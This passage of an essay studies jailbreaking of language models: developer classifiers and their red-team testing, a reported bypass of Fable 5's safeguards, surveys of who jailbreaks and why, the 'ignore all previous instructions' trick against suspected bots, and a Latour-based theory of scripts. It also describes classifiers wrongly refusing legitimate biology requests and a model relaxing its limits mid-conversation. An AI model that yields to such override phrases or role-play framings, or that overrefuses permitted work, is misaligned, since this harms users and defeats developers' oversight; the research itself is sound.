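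The safeguards have a large effect. In one test, Anthropic switched them off and gave Mythos 5.1 a set of known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. The model wrote a fully working attack in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic didn't report cyber results for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers fired so consistently during these tests that its scores would have been nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when they fire. Fable 5.1 users therefore get an older model's abilities for cybersecurity work, even though they are using the same weights as Mythos customers.

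Norms built into a road are harder to vary by user than rules for using a language model, since a speed cushion exempts vehicles only by their width. Anthropic can set different rules for a vetted laboratory and an unvetted user, even if both send the same request to the same model, and it can change either set of rules without changing the model.

Only the outer layers can be removed from the model in this way. Safety training changes the model's weights, so Mythos 5.1 also declines most harmful requests. Anthropic has to keep a separate "helpful-only" version, without this training, for testing.

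Outer layers can also be hard for users to see. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to treat some requests for help with developing advanced AI models differently from requests about hacking or biology. The original system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said that the safeguards for these AI development requests "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still have answered, but Anthropic would have made its answers less useful by methods such as changing the user's prompt. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

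Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. In the revised card, Anthropic describes a safeguard that, like the others, hands such requests to an Opus model. A user who sees a refusal, or a notice that another model has taken over, can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may conclude that the task is hard. Rosenberger made a similar complaint about bench dividers.

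### Why training gives way

Developers add outer layers partly because safety training is unreliable by itself. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed two explanations for this unreliability that researchers still use.

One reason these norms can fail is that a model's training has *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to follow instructions and penalise it for refusing harmless requests, but they also train it to refuse harmful ones. Most requests do not bring these aims into conflict. When one does, the outcome depends on which aim influences the model more in that situation, and a user may be able to make the model more likely to answer.

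The other is *mismatched generalisation*. To generalise is to apply what one has learned to new cases. A model acquires its abilities from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it may be able to help with a harmful task in situations unlike those in which it learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the idea and adds that safety training tends to fit a model too closely to the patterns in the training examples.

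Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can do a harmful task in 1,000 kinds of situation and has learned to refuse in 990 of them. In a test that picks situations at random, it will refuse about 99% of the time, but a person determined to get an answer can keep looking until he finds one of the other ten. So a high refusal rate on a standard set of questions is weak evidence of how well a model will resist someone trying to defeat it.

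Neither explanation is established. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair "a prominent hypothesis" and describes the specific reasons for failure as poorly understood. A model that answers when it should refuse may have learned the rule too narrowly or followed a stronger instruction, and it can be hard to tell which.

Refusal doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable. Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most tests of ability, but without a system prompt it gave harmless responses less often (94.67% against 97.09%). Anthropic's reviewers noticed that it sometimes began to help before it knew what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a long conversation.

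A model's developer has to search for the gaps in its training, whereas an engineer at a level crossing can see that the opposite lane is open. Developers usually search by having people attack the model on purpose, which is called *red teaming*.

### Classifiers under attack

Anthropic has made the best-documented attempt to make up for these weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. This list is also called a constitution, but it is separate from the one that describes Claude's values. A helpful-only model then wrote large numbers of questions and answers on both permitted and forbidden subjects. The researchers used these to train one classifier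 to check users' messages and another to check the guarded model's replies.

The second classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each *token*, a word or part of a word, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate goes above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

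Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a subject. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get ten forbidden questions answered. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let it keep sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged a violation.

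The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers built an improved version. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the improved version, which added few refusals in ordinary use, faced only automated tests.

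Human attackers did eventually get through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that someone found one universal jailbreak during a bug bounty. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack a system of the 2025 type again, using eight questions. The attackers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. Four of these worked on all eight questions, and finding one took 27 hours on average.

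One weakness was that the output classifier judged an answer without seeing the question. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both, and attackers found two serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries. That is about half the earlier rate, but the difference could be due to chance, because attackers would have found only about four on average if the new classifier had been no better than the old pair.

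Reading everything twice as carefully costs more, and the single classifier was about 50% more expensive to run than the pair. The researchers reduced the cost by adding a cheap first stage that only decides which conversations need a closer look. It can afford to be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal. In the final system the first stage is a probe, which needs very little extra computing because it reuses numbers that the model has already produced. In its simplest form it calculates

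p = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is a list of the model's internal values at one token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged scores over several tokens during training so that a single odd word would not set off the alarm.

The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody had found one for an intermediate version either, until experts outside the bounty programme worked hard with automated tools and found universal jailbreaks. All the researchers worked for Anthropic, so independent results matter.

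### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measures safeguards partly by how long its experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, the institute's Xander Davies puts the times at about ten minutes and seven hours. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

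The improvement is also uneven. Davies says it took about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had put their effort into the dangers they considered worst. Results also varied between companies, with safeguards on some of the latest models taking around half an hour to break and others around five hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the longest time from 2025, but the subject and the model were different, so we can't tell from it whether progress has stopped.

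Anthropic's September system card describes outside tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract information on 200 harmful or borderline subjects and got something useful on two, both borderline. Anthropic still describes jailbreaking its classifiers as extremely difficult but possible.

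Expert hours measure the work needed to discover a jailbreak, which may be much more than the work needed to use one that somebody else has found. Delete tunes for diesel trucks also took more work to develop than to use. But a truck's maker can't easily modify a pickup that has already left the factory, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once. This helps only if the company learns of the jailbreak, which is one reason to pay people to report jailbreaks.

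### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

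According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a jailbreak had prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had got round the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

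Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the breach as minor, though outsiders could repeat the comparison with other models. The company trained a new classifier that stops the reported method more than 99% of the time, a clear case of re-inscription. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during everyday programming, which hindered people who had never tried to get round anything.

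Anthropic and its partners then began work on a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a method adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, however cleverly it defeats the safeguards. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon researchers' method would presumably have been rated at or near 0, yet it led to a suspension of almost three weeks.

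### Harmless requests that get refused

Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers still produces nothing dangerous. It calls this band of requests a *safety margin*, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic mentions in a statement on access to the model that many users complained the safeguards were too broad.

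An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups of users. Suppose that a classifier flags 500 out of a million requests, the 0.05% reported for the system of January 2026. If virologists sent 1,000 of those requests and the classifier flagged 400 of them, it would refuse virologists 40% of the time, while hardly anyone else would notice it. The virologist figures are invented, but biologists faced an even higher refusal rate when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company released the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to hold it back from everyone for weeks or months.

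In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The change was meant mainly to help doctors, nurses and people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

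The rewritten rules helped because they described harmless questions more precisely, but precision can't do much when a virologist has a legitimate reason to ask exactly what a weapons maker would ask. For such cases, Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens the biology safeguards for approved applicants once they have proved who they are.

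## Who jailbreaks language models, and why

The wording of a request often does not show why someone wants the answer, so researchers have surveyed and interviewed users, collected the prompts they share, and searched records of their conversations with models. Each method has gaps. Criminals seldom volunteer for interviews, and people who share a prompt rarely explain why they wrote it.

### How often people try

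Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. The sample closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of those surveyed, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of these weekly users gave usable answers to the full questionnaire. About 28% of these 906 had tried at least once to get something the chatbot had deliberately refused. If the same was true of all weekly users, about one British adult in ten had tried.

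More than half of the regular users could not remember a refusal. Of the 351 who could, 231, or about two-thirds, had tried to get past one. The survey's definition was broad, though, so someone who reworded a question once counted the same as someone who spent a weekend trying. The published results also don't show how many attempts worked. Grosse and Ebert themselves wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would better describe most of this behaviour.

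Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked at what people typed instead of asking them about it. They combined six public collections containing 2.2 million conversations and used software to score each side's toxicity, which is roughly how abusive, threatening or obscene a text is. If the user's side scored above a threshold, they counted the conversation as a jailbreak attempt, and if the model's side did too, they counted the attempt as successful. About 110,000 conversations (5%) counted as attempts, and a third of those counted as successful.

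The 5% figure is a poor estimate of how common jailbreaking is. The researchers ignored intent because it is hard to measure, so someone who swears at a chatbot over a technical problem could count as a jailbreaker, while someone who asks politely for a poison might not. Their collections also include conversations from hacking events and from a website that encouraged people to post their wildest exchanges.

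The same problem affects their main finding, that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary conversations. They compared the two on features such as length, vocabulary and readability, and found mostly negligible differences. They conclude that users' attacks have reached a natural limit of sophistication, but the result may only mean that rude messages are about as complex as polite ones.

In the one large collection of dated conversations, users' messages stayed roughly as toxic over time, while the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute the change to updates to the model. Ordinary users apparently did not become more aggressive in response, though many could have changed their methods without changing their tone.

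### Who writes the prompts

Some people write jailbreaks for others to use. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. The researchers take this to suggest that most of the people writing them were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest produced 36 in about eight months.

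*Do Anything Now* also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of prompts that software grouped by similar wording and whose authors may never have been in contact. Most clusters had fewer than nine prompts, typically came from two accounts and lasted about six weeks. The 11 larger ones involved 24 accounts on average and lasted about seven months. Shen and colleagues think these may have grown larger and lasted longer because their prompts worked, so people copied and varied them. Some authors asked others not to share their prompts on public sites, where the model's developer might notice them.

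These figures describe the people who share jailbreaks. Nobody counted the people who copied and used one, and there could be far more of them, as there were with phone jailbreaks. The study can't show what those people wanted either, since the researchers tested how well the prompts worked on forbidden questions written by a language model.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people to learn why people jailbreak language models. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. The group included machine-learning engineers, doctoral students, an artist, a professional security tester and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews averaged nearly an hour, and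 the researchers asked participants to demonstrate an attack if they were willing.

Almost all of the participants were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview. The British survey suggests that this does not fully explain the imbalance, since women made up 42% of its regular chatbot users but only 26% of those who had tried to get past a chatbot's refusal.

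Inie and her colleagues used *grounded theory*, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what participants tell them. It helps researchers discover motives a questionnaire would have left out, but it does not show how common each motive is among jailbreakers. The participants were also the most visible enthusiasts during a single winter, when jailbreaking was new and hardly anyone did it for a living.

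### Curiosity and play

Most of the people interviewed for *Summon a demon and bind it* attacked models for fun. One wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, a character from Tolkien, and Drax, a Marvel superhero. He got a story in which the two sat in the woods discussing their feelings, and he liked it better. Others made a game of getting a model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead, and players of such games want the answer only as proof that they have won.

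Curiosity was the other common motive. One participant described starting with an idle question about what a model would do and getting trapped for an hour or two. Most attacks took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon. Some participants also had an audience to please, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a pop song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of Chaucer.

The British survey is the only one of these studies that counted people's motives. Among the 231 people who had tried to get past a refusal, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted particular information. These add up to more than 231 because 103 people gave two or all three reasons. The motives are self-reported, and the questionnaire listed only these three, so someone with another motive, such as anger at the company or planning a fraud, would have had to write it in.

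### Wrong refusals and forbidden fiction

Two people wrote in their own reasons. One knew that the chatbot had misinterpreted a request and was sure of "doing nothing wrong". The other was writing a book with the chatbot's help and needed a gory scene.

No study here counts how many people jailbreak a model because it has wrongly refused them. Many have had reason to, including the biologists whose questions Fable 5 blocked at its launch. The survey's results do not show what the 120 people looking for information wanted to know, so some of them may also have been wrongly refused. People who are wrongly refused may accept the developer's rule and object only to how the model or its classifier applied it. A more accurate classifier would remove their reason for jailbreaking, but would make no difference to people who do it as a game.

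The evidence on sexual requests is similarly thin. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents 609 test prompts built from conversations that members of a Korean online forum had posted. The members had been testing or playing with a social chatbot, a program designed for companionship. The researchers describe a tendency to start sexual conversations with humanlike chatbots or try to "tame" them. These users chose what to post, so the collection shows what they thought would amuse or impress other members. People who want a model to write erotica for their own use have less reason to publish the results.

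The toxicity scores used by Creo and colleagues probably pick up many conversations of this kind, but they can't distinguish a novelist's murder scene from a threat. Researchers therefore have large counts of offensive text and a few explanations from users, but no data linking the two.

### Pay and crime

Developers pay some people to jailbreak their models, as Anthropic did when it offered prizes for universal jailbreaks. Company records make money the easiest motive to document, but it overlaps with the others. Some people in the interview study already worked on professional red teams, and another participant said he wanted to be hired for such work. A hobbyist who publishes an attack may be doing it both for fun and to find a job.

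Crime is the hardest motive to measure. Everyone interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* denied any interest in doing harm or breaking the law, but the researchers acknowledge that people would be unlikely to tell them about illegal activity. They also defined red teaming, the activity they were studying, as non-malicious, which would have excluded a fraudster even if he had agreed to an interview. The study is therefore good evidence that people jailbreak models for harmless reasons, but it provides no evidence that criminals rarely jailbreak them.

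Criminals do use jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues cite research that found jailbreaks in underground services built on public models. But no one has published a count of criminal jailbreaks comparable to the EPA's estimate of the number of altered trucks. Even a reliable figure for the criminal share of jailbreaks would be a poor measure of the danger, because one competent attacker can do more harm than thousands of people asking for silly stories.

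### Exposing a suspected bot

*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) discusses social media users who try these methods on accounts they suspect are language models posting propaganda. They reply to such an account by telling it to abandon its instructions and do something harmless and absurd. In the paper's example, an account with a Russian flag that has been posting about the war in Ukraine responds with a recipe for cupcakes.

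The paper proposes exposing bots this way as a nonviolent means of calming political conflict, on the grounds that hostile posts will alarm people less if they know a machine wrote them. It does not test the idea. The example is a widely shared screenshot that the researchers label as unverified, and they leave for future work the questions of how often the method exposes bots and whether it changes readers' minds.

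This is a jailbreak only in a loose sense, because developers don't train models to withhold cupcake recipes. The user is opposing the program of the bot's operator, who wants the account to pass for a person with strong opinions. The platform may be on the user's side if it wants to remove fake accounts.

The model's developer has reasons to support either the operator or the user. A model that follows OpenAI's Model Spec should put the operator first and refuse to talk about cupcakes. But Day and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported five operations that used language models to manipulate public opinion, and it presumably does not want its models to serve them well. Training a model to follow honest operators' instructions more reliably also makes a propagandist's bot harder to expose.

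The researchers recognise that a bot that resists the trick may seem more authentic than before. They worry less about mistaking a real person for a bot, because a person who gets such a reply will just be confused. This is reasonable for a single reply, but a person whom dozens of strangers accuse of being a machine might be more than confused. A human propagandist who posts a recipe as a joke could also be mistaken for a bot.

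### Alchemists and liberators

When Inie and colleagues asked participants what they called their activity, only two said "jailbreaking". Six said "prompt engineering" and four said "red teaming". Participants also used at least 18 other terms, including "alchemy", "spellcasting" and "scrying". One participant liked the language of spells and demons because it reminded him that he was playing with things he did not understand.

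Their metaphors for the model were just as varied. The most common was a fortress with walls, guards and back doors. Others described steering the model like a vehicle or bending it like a material. A few times they described it as a captive or a servant, and one participant talked about subjugating the models, then asked the researchers not to attribute the remark to him.

A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator describes jailbreaking as setting models free. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* reports that he published a prompt for "liberating" OpenAI's GPT-4o within hours of its release in May 2024. Anyone could copy the prompt until OpenAI blocked it. The word "jailbreak" came from phones, whose owners freed a device so that they could do more with it, but Pliny talks as if the model itself were imprisoned.

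In Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny and a colleague discuss the philosophy of "AI liberation". The programme's description says they refuse to "lobotomize" models for the sake of safety. They lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers that vets its members for skill and integrity and wants AI security work to be done in the open. Pliny also turned down an invitation to one of Anthropic's jailbreaking challenges. According to Latent Space, he predicted a method of using Claude for malicious tasks 11 months before Anthropic disclosed a case of it. On this account, he campaigns against restrictions but also works as a security researcher who warns about misuse.

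While the talk of lobotomies implies that safeguards do too much, people can also object to a company's control over its models because they think the safeguards are too weak. One participant in the interview study wanted the public to see that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could not keep powerful models under control, because a clever opponent could make them "break down immediately". Both views give people a reason to publish jailbreaks, but nobody has counted how many people hold either view.

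The prompts are an unreliable guide to such beliefs. Keturakis (2024), in *Artificial Stupidity and Jailbreaks as a Form of Algorithmic Creativity*, analysed typical examples as short stories. He sees them as a creative refusal to use a technology as its maker intended, and finds that one of the most effective plots is a revolt for freedom. He attributes this to models imitating human communication, which is full of such stories. If he is right, an author with no political views might write about a rebellious machine just because the story works.

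*Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Warwick, examines about 500 prompts and policy texts. It treats jailbreaks as "counter-conduct", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for resistance that arises within a system of control and uses its rules. Some prompt writers present jailbreaking as a moral crusade, and others as playful vandalism. The dissertation includes no interviews, so it shows how these people wrote but not what they believed. They may have written about rebellion because that story worked on the model. A researcher could ask them whether they would still use it if a duller story worked just as well.

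## The argument that jailbreaking is de-inscription

*Power at the Prompt* takes its word for jailbreaking from Foucault. Another possible term is de-inscription, from Akrich and Latour's glossary. A guest who walks out with the hotel's key and a user who gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot both seem to have left a role built into the thing they are using. For jailbreaking to count as de-inscription, a language model must have a script and jailbreakers must leave the role it gives them. No published author seems to have argued this step by step, so the four premises below are a reconstruction from Akrich and Latour's definitions, and any errors in it are not theirs.

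### Latour's readers on AI

Latour wrote very little about AI. Venturini (2023), in *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, found only one paper devoted to it, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers. They discuss the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and must tell which is which. Latour does not see why the test matters. He imagines the same test for a labourer with a shovel and an earth-moving machine. Anyone could tell them apart, and people build such machines because they are not the labourer's equal. He also thinks it unrealistic to test a person and a machine in isolation, since neither does much thinking without other people and equipment.

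Venturini applies this to chatbots. He draws on actor-network theory's idea that no program of action succeeds if a single actor has to carry it out, and argues that an AI system exists only through the people and machines that support it. This fits refusals, which depend on classifiers, account records and the company's control of its computers as well as on the model's weights. His view that machines are usually more specialised than people fits language models less well. It is true of an earth mover, but he also writes that one can recognise a chatbot by its ability to answer questions on any subject.

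Other writers borrow from the theory more selectively. *The Role of Generative AI in Facilitating Social Interactions* (2025), a review of research, uses it to argue that a storytelling app or a communication aid shapes, and sometimes restricts, how people deal with each other. Lungu (2025), in *Large Language Models as Revolutionary Media Objects*, combines it with other theories to describe what is new about language models as media. Unlike the argument about jailbreaking, neither depends much on the idea of a script.

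### The four premises

1. A model's safety behaviour is part of a script that its developer has inscribed.
2. The script prescribes a role to the user.
3. A user who jailbreaks the model leaves that role.
4. The developer answers by re-inscription, as locksmiths and road engineers do.

Akrich and Latour define de-inscription as withdrawal from prescribed behaviour, so the conclusion that jailbreaking is de-inscription follows without the claim about re-inscription. Even a jailbreak that no developer noticed would count. The argument includes the claim about re-inscription because the comparison with locks and barriers would be of little use if it held only for the jailbreak itself and not for what people did next.

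### A script that nobody wrote line by line

An engineer chooses the height of a speed bump, but nobody chooses the billions of weights in a language model. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence: How Algorithms Communicate without Understanding* describes techniques by which machines learn to do tasks in ways their programmers did not intend and sometimes cannot understand. One could object that a refusal produced this way is a disposition the model has picked up, which nobody inscribed.

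Latour defines inscription more broadly. In a note to *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, he adds that it need not go from people to machines. One of his examples is a car manual whose instructions have become common habits in a culture. A driving instructor instils those habits by correcting a learner until the right responses come reliably, not by writing them in line by line. A rater who marks down an AI model's harmful answers is doing something similar.

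Developers also start from a text, such as Anthropic's constitution. For the argument to hold, people need only have written this text before the training, so that an analyst can compare it with what the model does afterwards. The magazine Naked Punch quotes a stronger description, in which the model "reads and keeps in mind" such a document during every training task.

The comparison will reveal some refusals that nobody wanted. Suppose a model declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because requests containing the word "kill" were often harmful in its training examples. The developer's program of action does not include this refusal, but the user still has to deal with it, just as Latour's grandmother had to deal with a door closer that no one had meant to keep her out. A language model's script therefore has to include the model's mistakes. The developer's published principles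 are good evidence of what it wanted, but an analyst can recover the script only by testing the model.

Alcaras and Ricci raise a different difficulty in *Does Generative AI Flip the Script?*, a call for papers for a 2026 conference in Toronto. They report Schulz-Schaeffer's (2025) argument that generative AI is not tied to any particular task and has no clearly delimited program of action. A chatbot, unlike a door closer, may help with a wedding speech and then a tax return. Alcaras and Ricci ask whether users now have to do the scripting themselves, by specifying a new task each time.

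This seems a good reason not to talk about a single script for everything people do with a language model. It is a weaker objection to talking about a script for refusals, which are much more specific, just as a speed bump has one purpose even though the road serves every kind of journey. "Do not help anyone make a nerve agent" is about as clear an instruction as "bring the key back to the front desk".

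In an abstract for another conference, Alcaras and Ricci, in *Studying LLMs-in-use*, add that the notion of a script has trouble with models because they are probabilistic. The same request may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses a certain request 95% of the time and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that somebody who sends it 20 times gets at least one answer is

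1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or nearly two in three. No speed bump lets every twentieth car across without a jolt. Akrich and Latour's devices mostly do the same thing every time until they break, so they had no need of a word for a prescription that holds nineteen times out of twenty. The premise survives this, but only if "inscribed" can mean that training has made a refusal likely.

### The doorman objection

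A jailbreak looks more like talking one's way past a doorman than wedging a door open. The user supplies a story or a false credential, and the model produces what it was supposed to withhold. A critic could say that a rule such as "do not explain how to make a firebomb" applies to the model, and restrains the user only because he needs the model for his answer. If a visitor talks his way into a building, the doorman has broken his instructions. By the same reasoning, the model leaves its role in a jailbreak, and the user merely talks it into leaving.

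Latour's mechanical door works in the same indirect way, which is part of the answer. He treats a hired porter and an automatic door closer as two solutions to the problem of visitors leaving the door open. With the closer, a spring has the task of shutting the door, and visitors feel the effect only through the spring. Latour still calls the effect on them a prescription, because they have to push hard or get out of the way quickly. The developer's restraint likewise reaches a user through the model, because a person who relies on the model for an answer has to ask for something the developer allows or do without.

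So the critic is right about the model and isn't wrong about the user. In the developer's script, the model declines and the user accepts the refusal. In a successful jailbreak, both depart from the script. Describing people and things in the same terms often seems perverse when the thing is a slab of concrete, but it is convenient here.

This answer does not remove the difference in method. A wedge works on a door closer without meaning anything, whereas a story works on a model because the model's output depends on what the story means. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the hypothetical example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker there would do it, but according to the article, language models comply with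 such requests, including some that are absurdly obvious.

A developer cannot fix this by training the model to ignore what users say about themselves. A speed bump cannot respond to what drivers say, so false excuses do not work on it, but it cannot make way for an ambulance either. If a model gives a fuller answer about drug overdoses to users who say they are nurses, it will sometimes give that answer to someone who is lying, but if it ignores the claim, it will be less useful to nurses. Road engineers do not have this choice with concrete, but a hotel manager does when deciding whether a clerk should take account of what guests say about themselves.

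The doorman is a poor comparison for some jailbreaks, however. It fits one of the two explanations in *Jailbroken*, competing objectives, because a visitor may also appeal to a doorman's wish to be helpful. It doesn't fit the other, mismatched generalisation, where the safety training never covered that form of request. Here the user persuades nobody and is more like a driver who has found the flat strip at the end of a speed bump. The comparison fits safety classifiers even less, since a classifier does not hold a conversation and a user has to disguise the text to get past it.

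In Latour's comparison of porters with hinges, a hinge takes almost all its work at installation and then needs only a little oil, while a porter needs managing every day and may still fail on the sixty-second day after two reliable months. Safety training is like the hinge in that the developer bears most of the cost before the product goes on sale, but the trained model can still fail unexpectedly, as a porter can. A hotel with a hundred doormen can hope that a trick that fools one will not fool the others. A company that runs one model in millions of conversations lacks that protection, although it can correct the model in all of them at once.

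### An empty box to type in

A chatbot presents its user with an empty box to type in. *The Prompt as Practice* describes the prompt as a medium through which people program a model's behaviour in a natural language such as English. A driver who goes round a crossing arm leaves the expected role by driving on the wrong side of the road, but if users are supposed to program the model by typing, it is hard to see how anything they type could take them outside theirs.

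But the physical act rarely decides the matter in the other cases either. The driver at the crossing uses his steering wheel as intended, and the hotel guest puts a small object in his pocket. Latour mentions the "user input" of a programming language as a place where engineers have inscribed a person whose behaviour is "both free and predetermined". She can type whatever she likes, but the engineers have already decided what the program will do with each kind of input. The empty box likewise accepts any text, but the usage policy and the refusals show that the company did not mean users to get any answer they liked.

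It is harder to say exactly where the role ends. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them, but it made an exception for users who repeatedly send prompts that break its policies. Some probing was therefore apparently part of the role.

Four people might respond to the same refusal in different ways. The first asks again in clearer words. The second explains, truthfully, that she is a nurse. The third, a used-car salesman, copies her explanation, and the fourth tells the model to play a character who has no rules. The first two have done nothing that a developer would want to prevent, since people normally rephrase a request when they are misunderstood, and the nurse has only supplied a relevant fact. The other two have left the role, even though the salesman sent exactly the same words as the nurse.

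The premise is therefore true of people who disguise a request or lie about it, but not of everyone who gets an answer after a refusal. Grosse and Ebert's count of British users who had tried to get past a refusal may include all four. Someone who gets a forbidden answer by accident is harder to classify, because Akrich and Latour's glossary describes actors as withdrawing according to their own antiprograms, and this person has none.

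Chat logs could show where users themselves think the line is. Alcaras and Ricci studied a different question, but their method would suit this one. For six months they had 32 workers bring in records of their conversations with models and discuss them in groups. They wanted to avoid relying on what workers say they do, since workers feel pressure to describe what they ought to do. In such a group, people who had reworded a refused request could explain whether they thought they were clearing up a mistake or getting away with something.

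### Patches and their limits

After Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained the classifier, which is a clear example of re-inscription. Other responses fit the term less well. A company may close a user's account, which is more like a hotel turning away a guest than soldering the ring on his key. It may also offer the model only to people it has checked, or relax a rule it decides was too strict.

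The premise describes much of what developers do after a jailbreak, but not all of it. In the glossary that Akrich and Latour wrote for Bijker and Law, designers can leave the complication to users. An identity check for biologists fits this description, because the applicant has to prove who she is. Closing an account does not, because it removes a person and leaves the arrangement as it was.

*Social shaping of information infrastructure* (2018), which retells the story of the hotel key, argues that whether people must follow an inscription or can avoid it depends on how irreversible the network around it is. A company that has published a model's weights for anyone to download can train a more resistant successor, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Two models with the same safety training may therefore constrain their users to very different degrees, depending on whether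 the company still controls the copies.

### Five cases

The premises so far concern an ordinary user who argues with a chatbot. The word "jailbreak" covers more than that, and some incidents look like jailbreaks but are not.

| Case | Who or what leaves a prescribed role | Evasion or tampering |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets a forbidden answer by conversation | The user and the model | Evasion |
| Someone retrains a downloaded model to stop refusing | The person who retrains it | Tampering |
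| A paid tester gets past the safeguards | The model | Evasion, with the developer's consent |
| A third party hides an instruction in a web page | The planted text and the model | Evasion |
| An AI agent goes beyond its authorised scope | The agent | Either, depending on what it alters |

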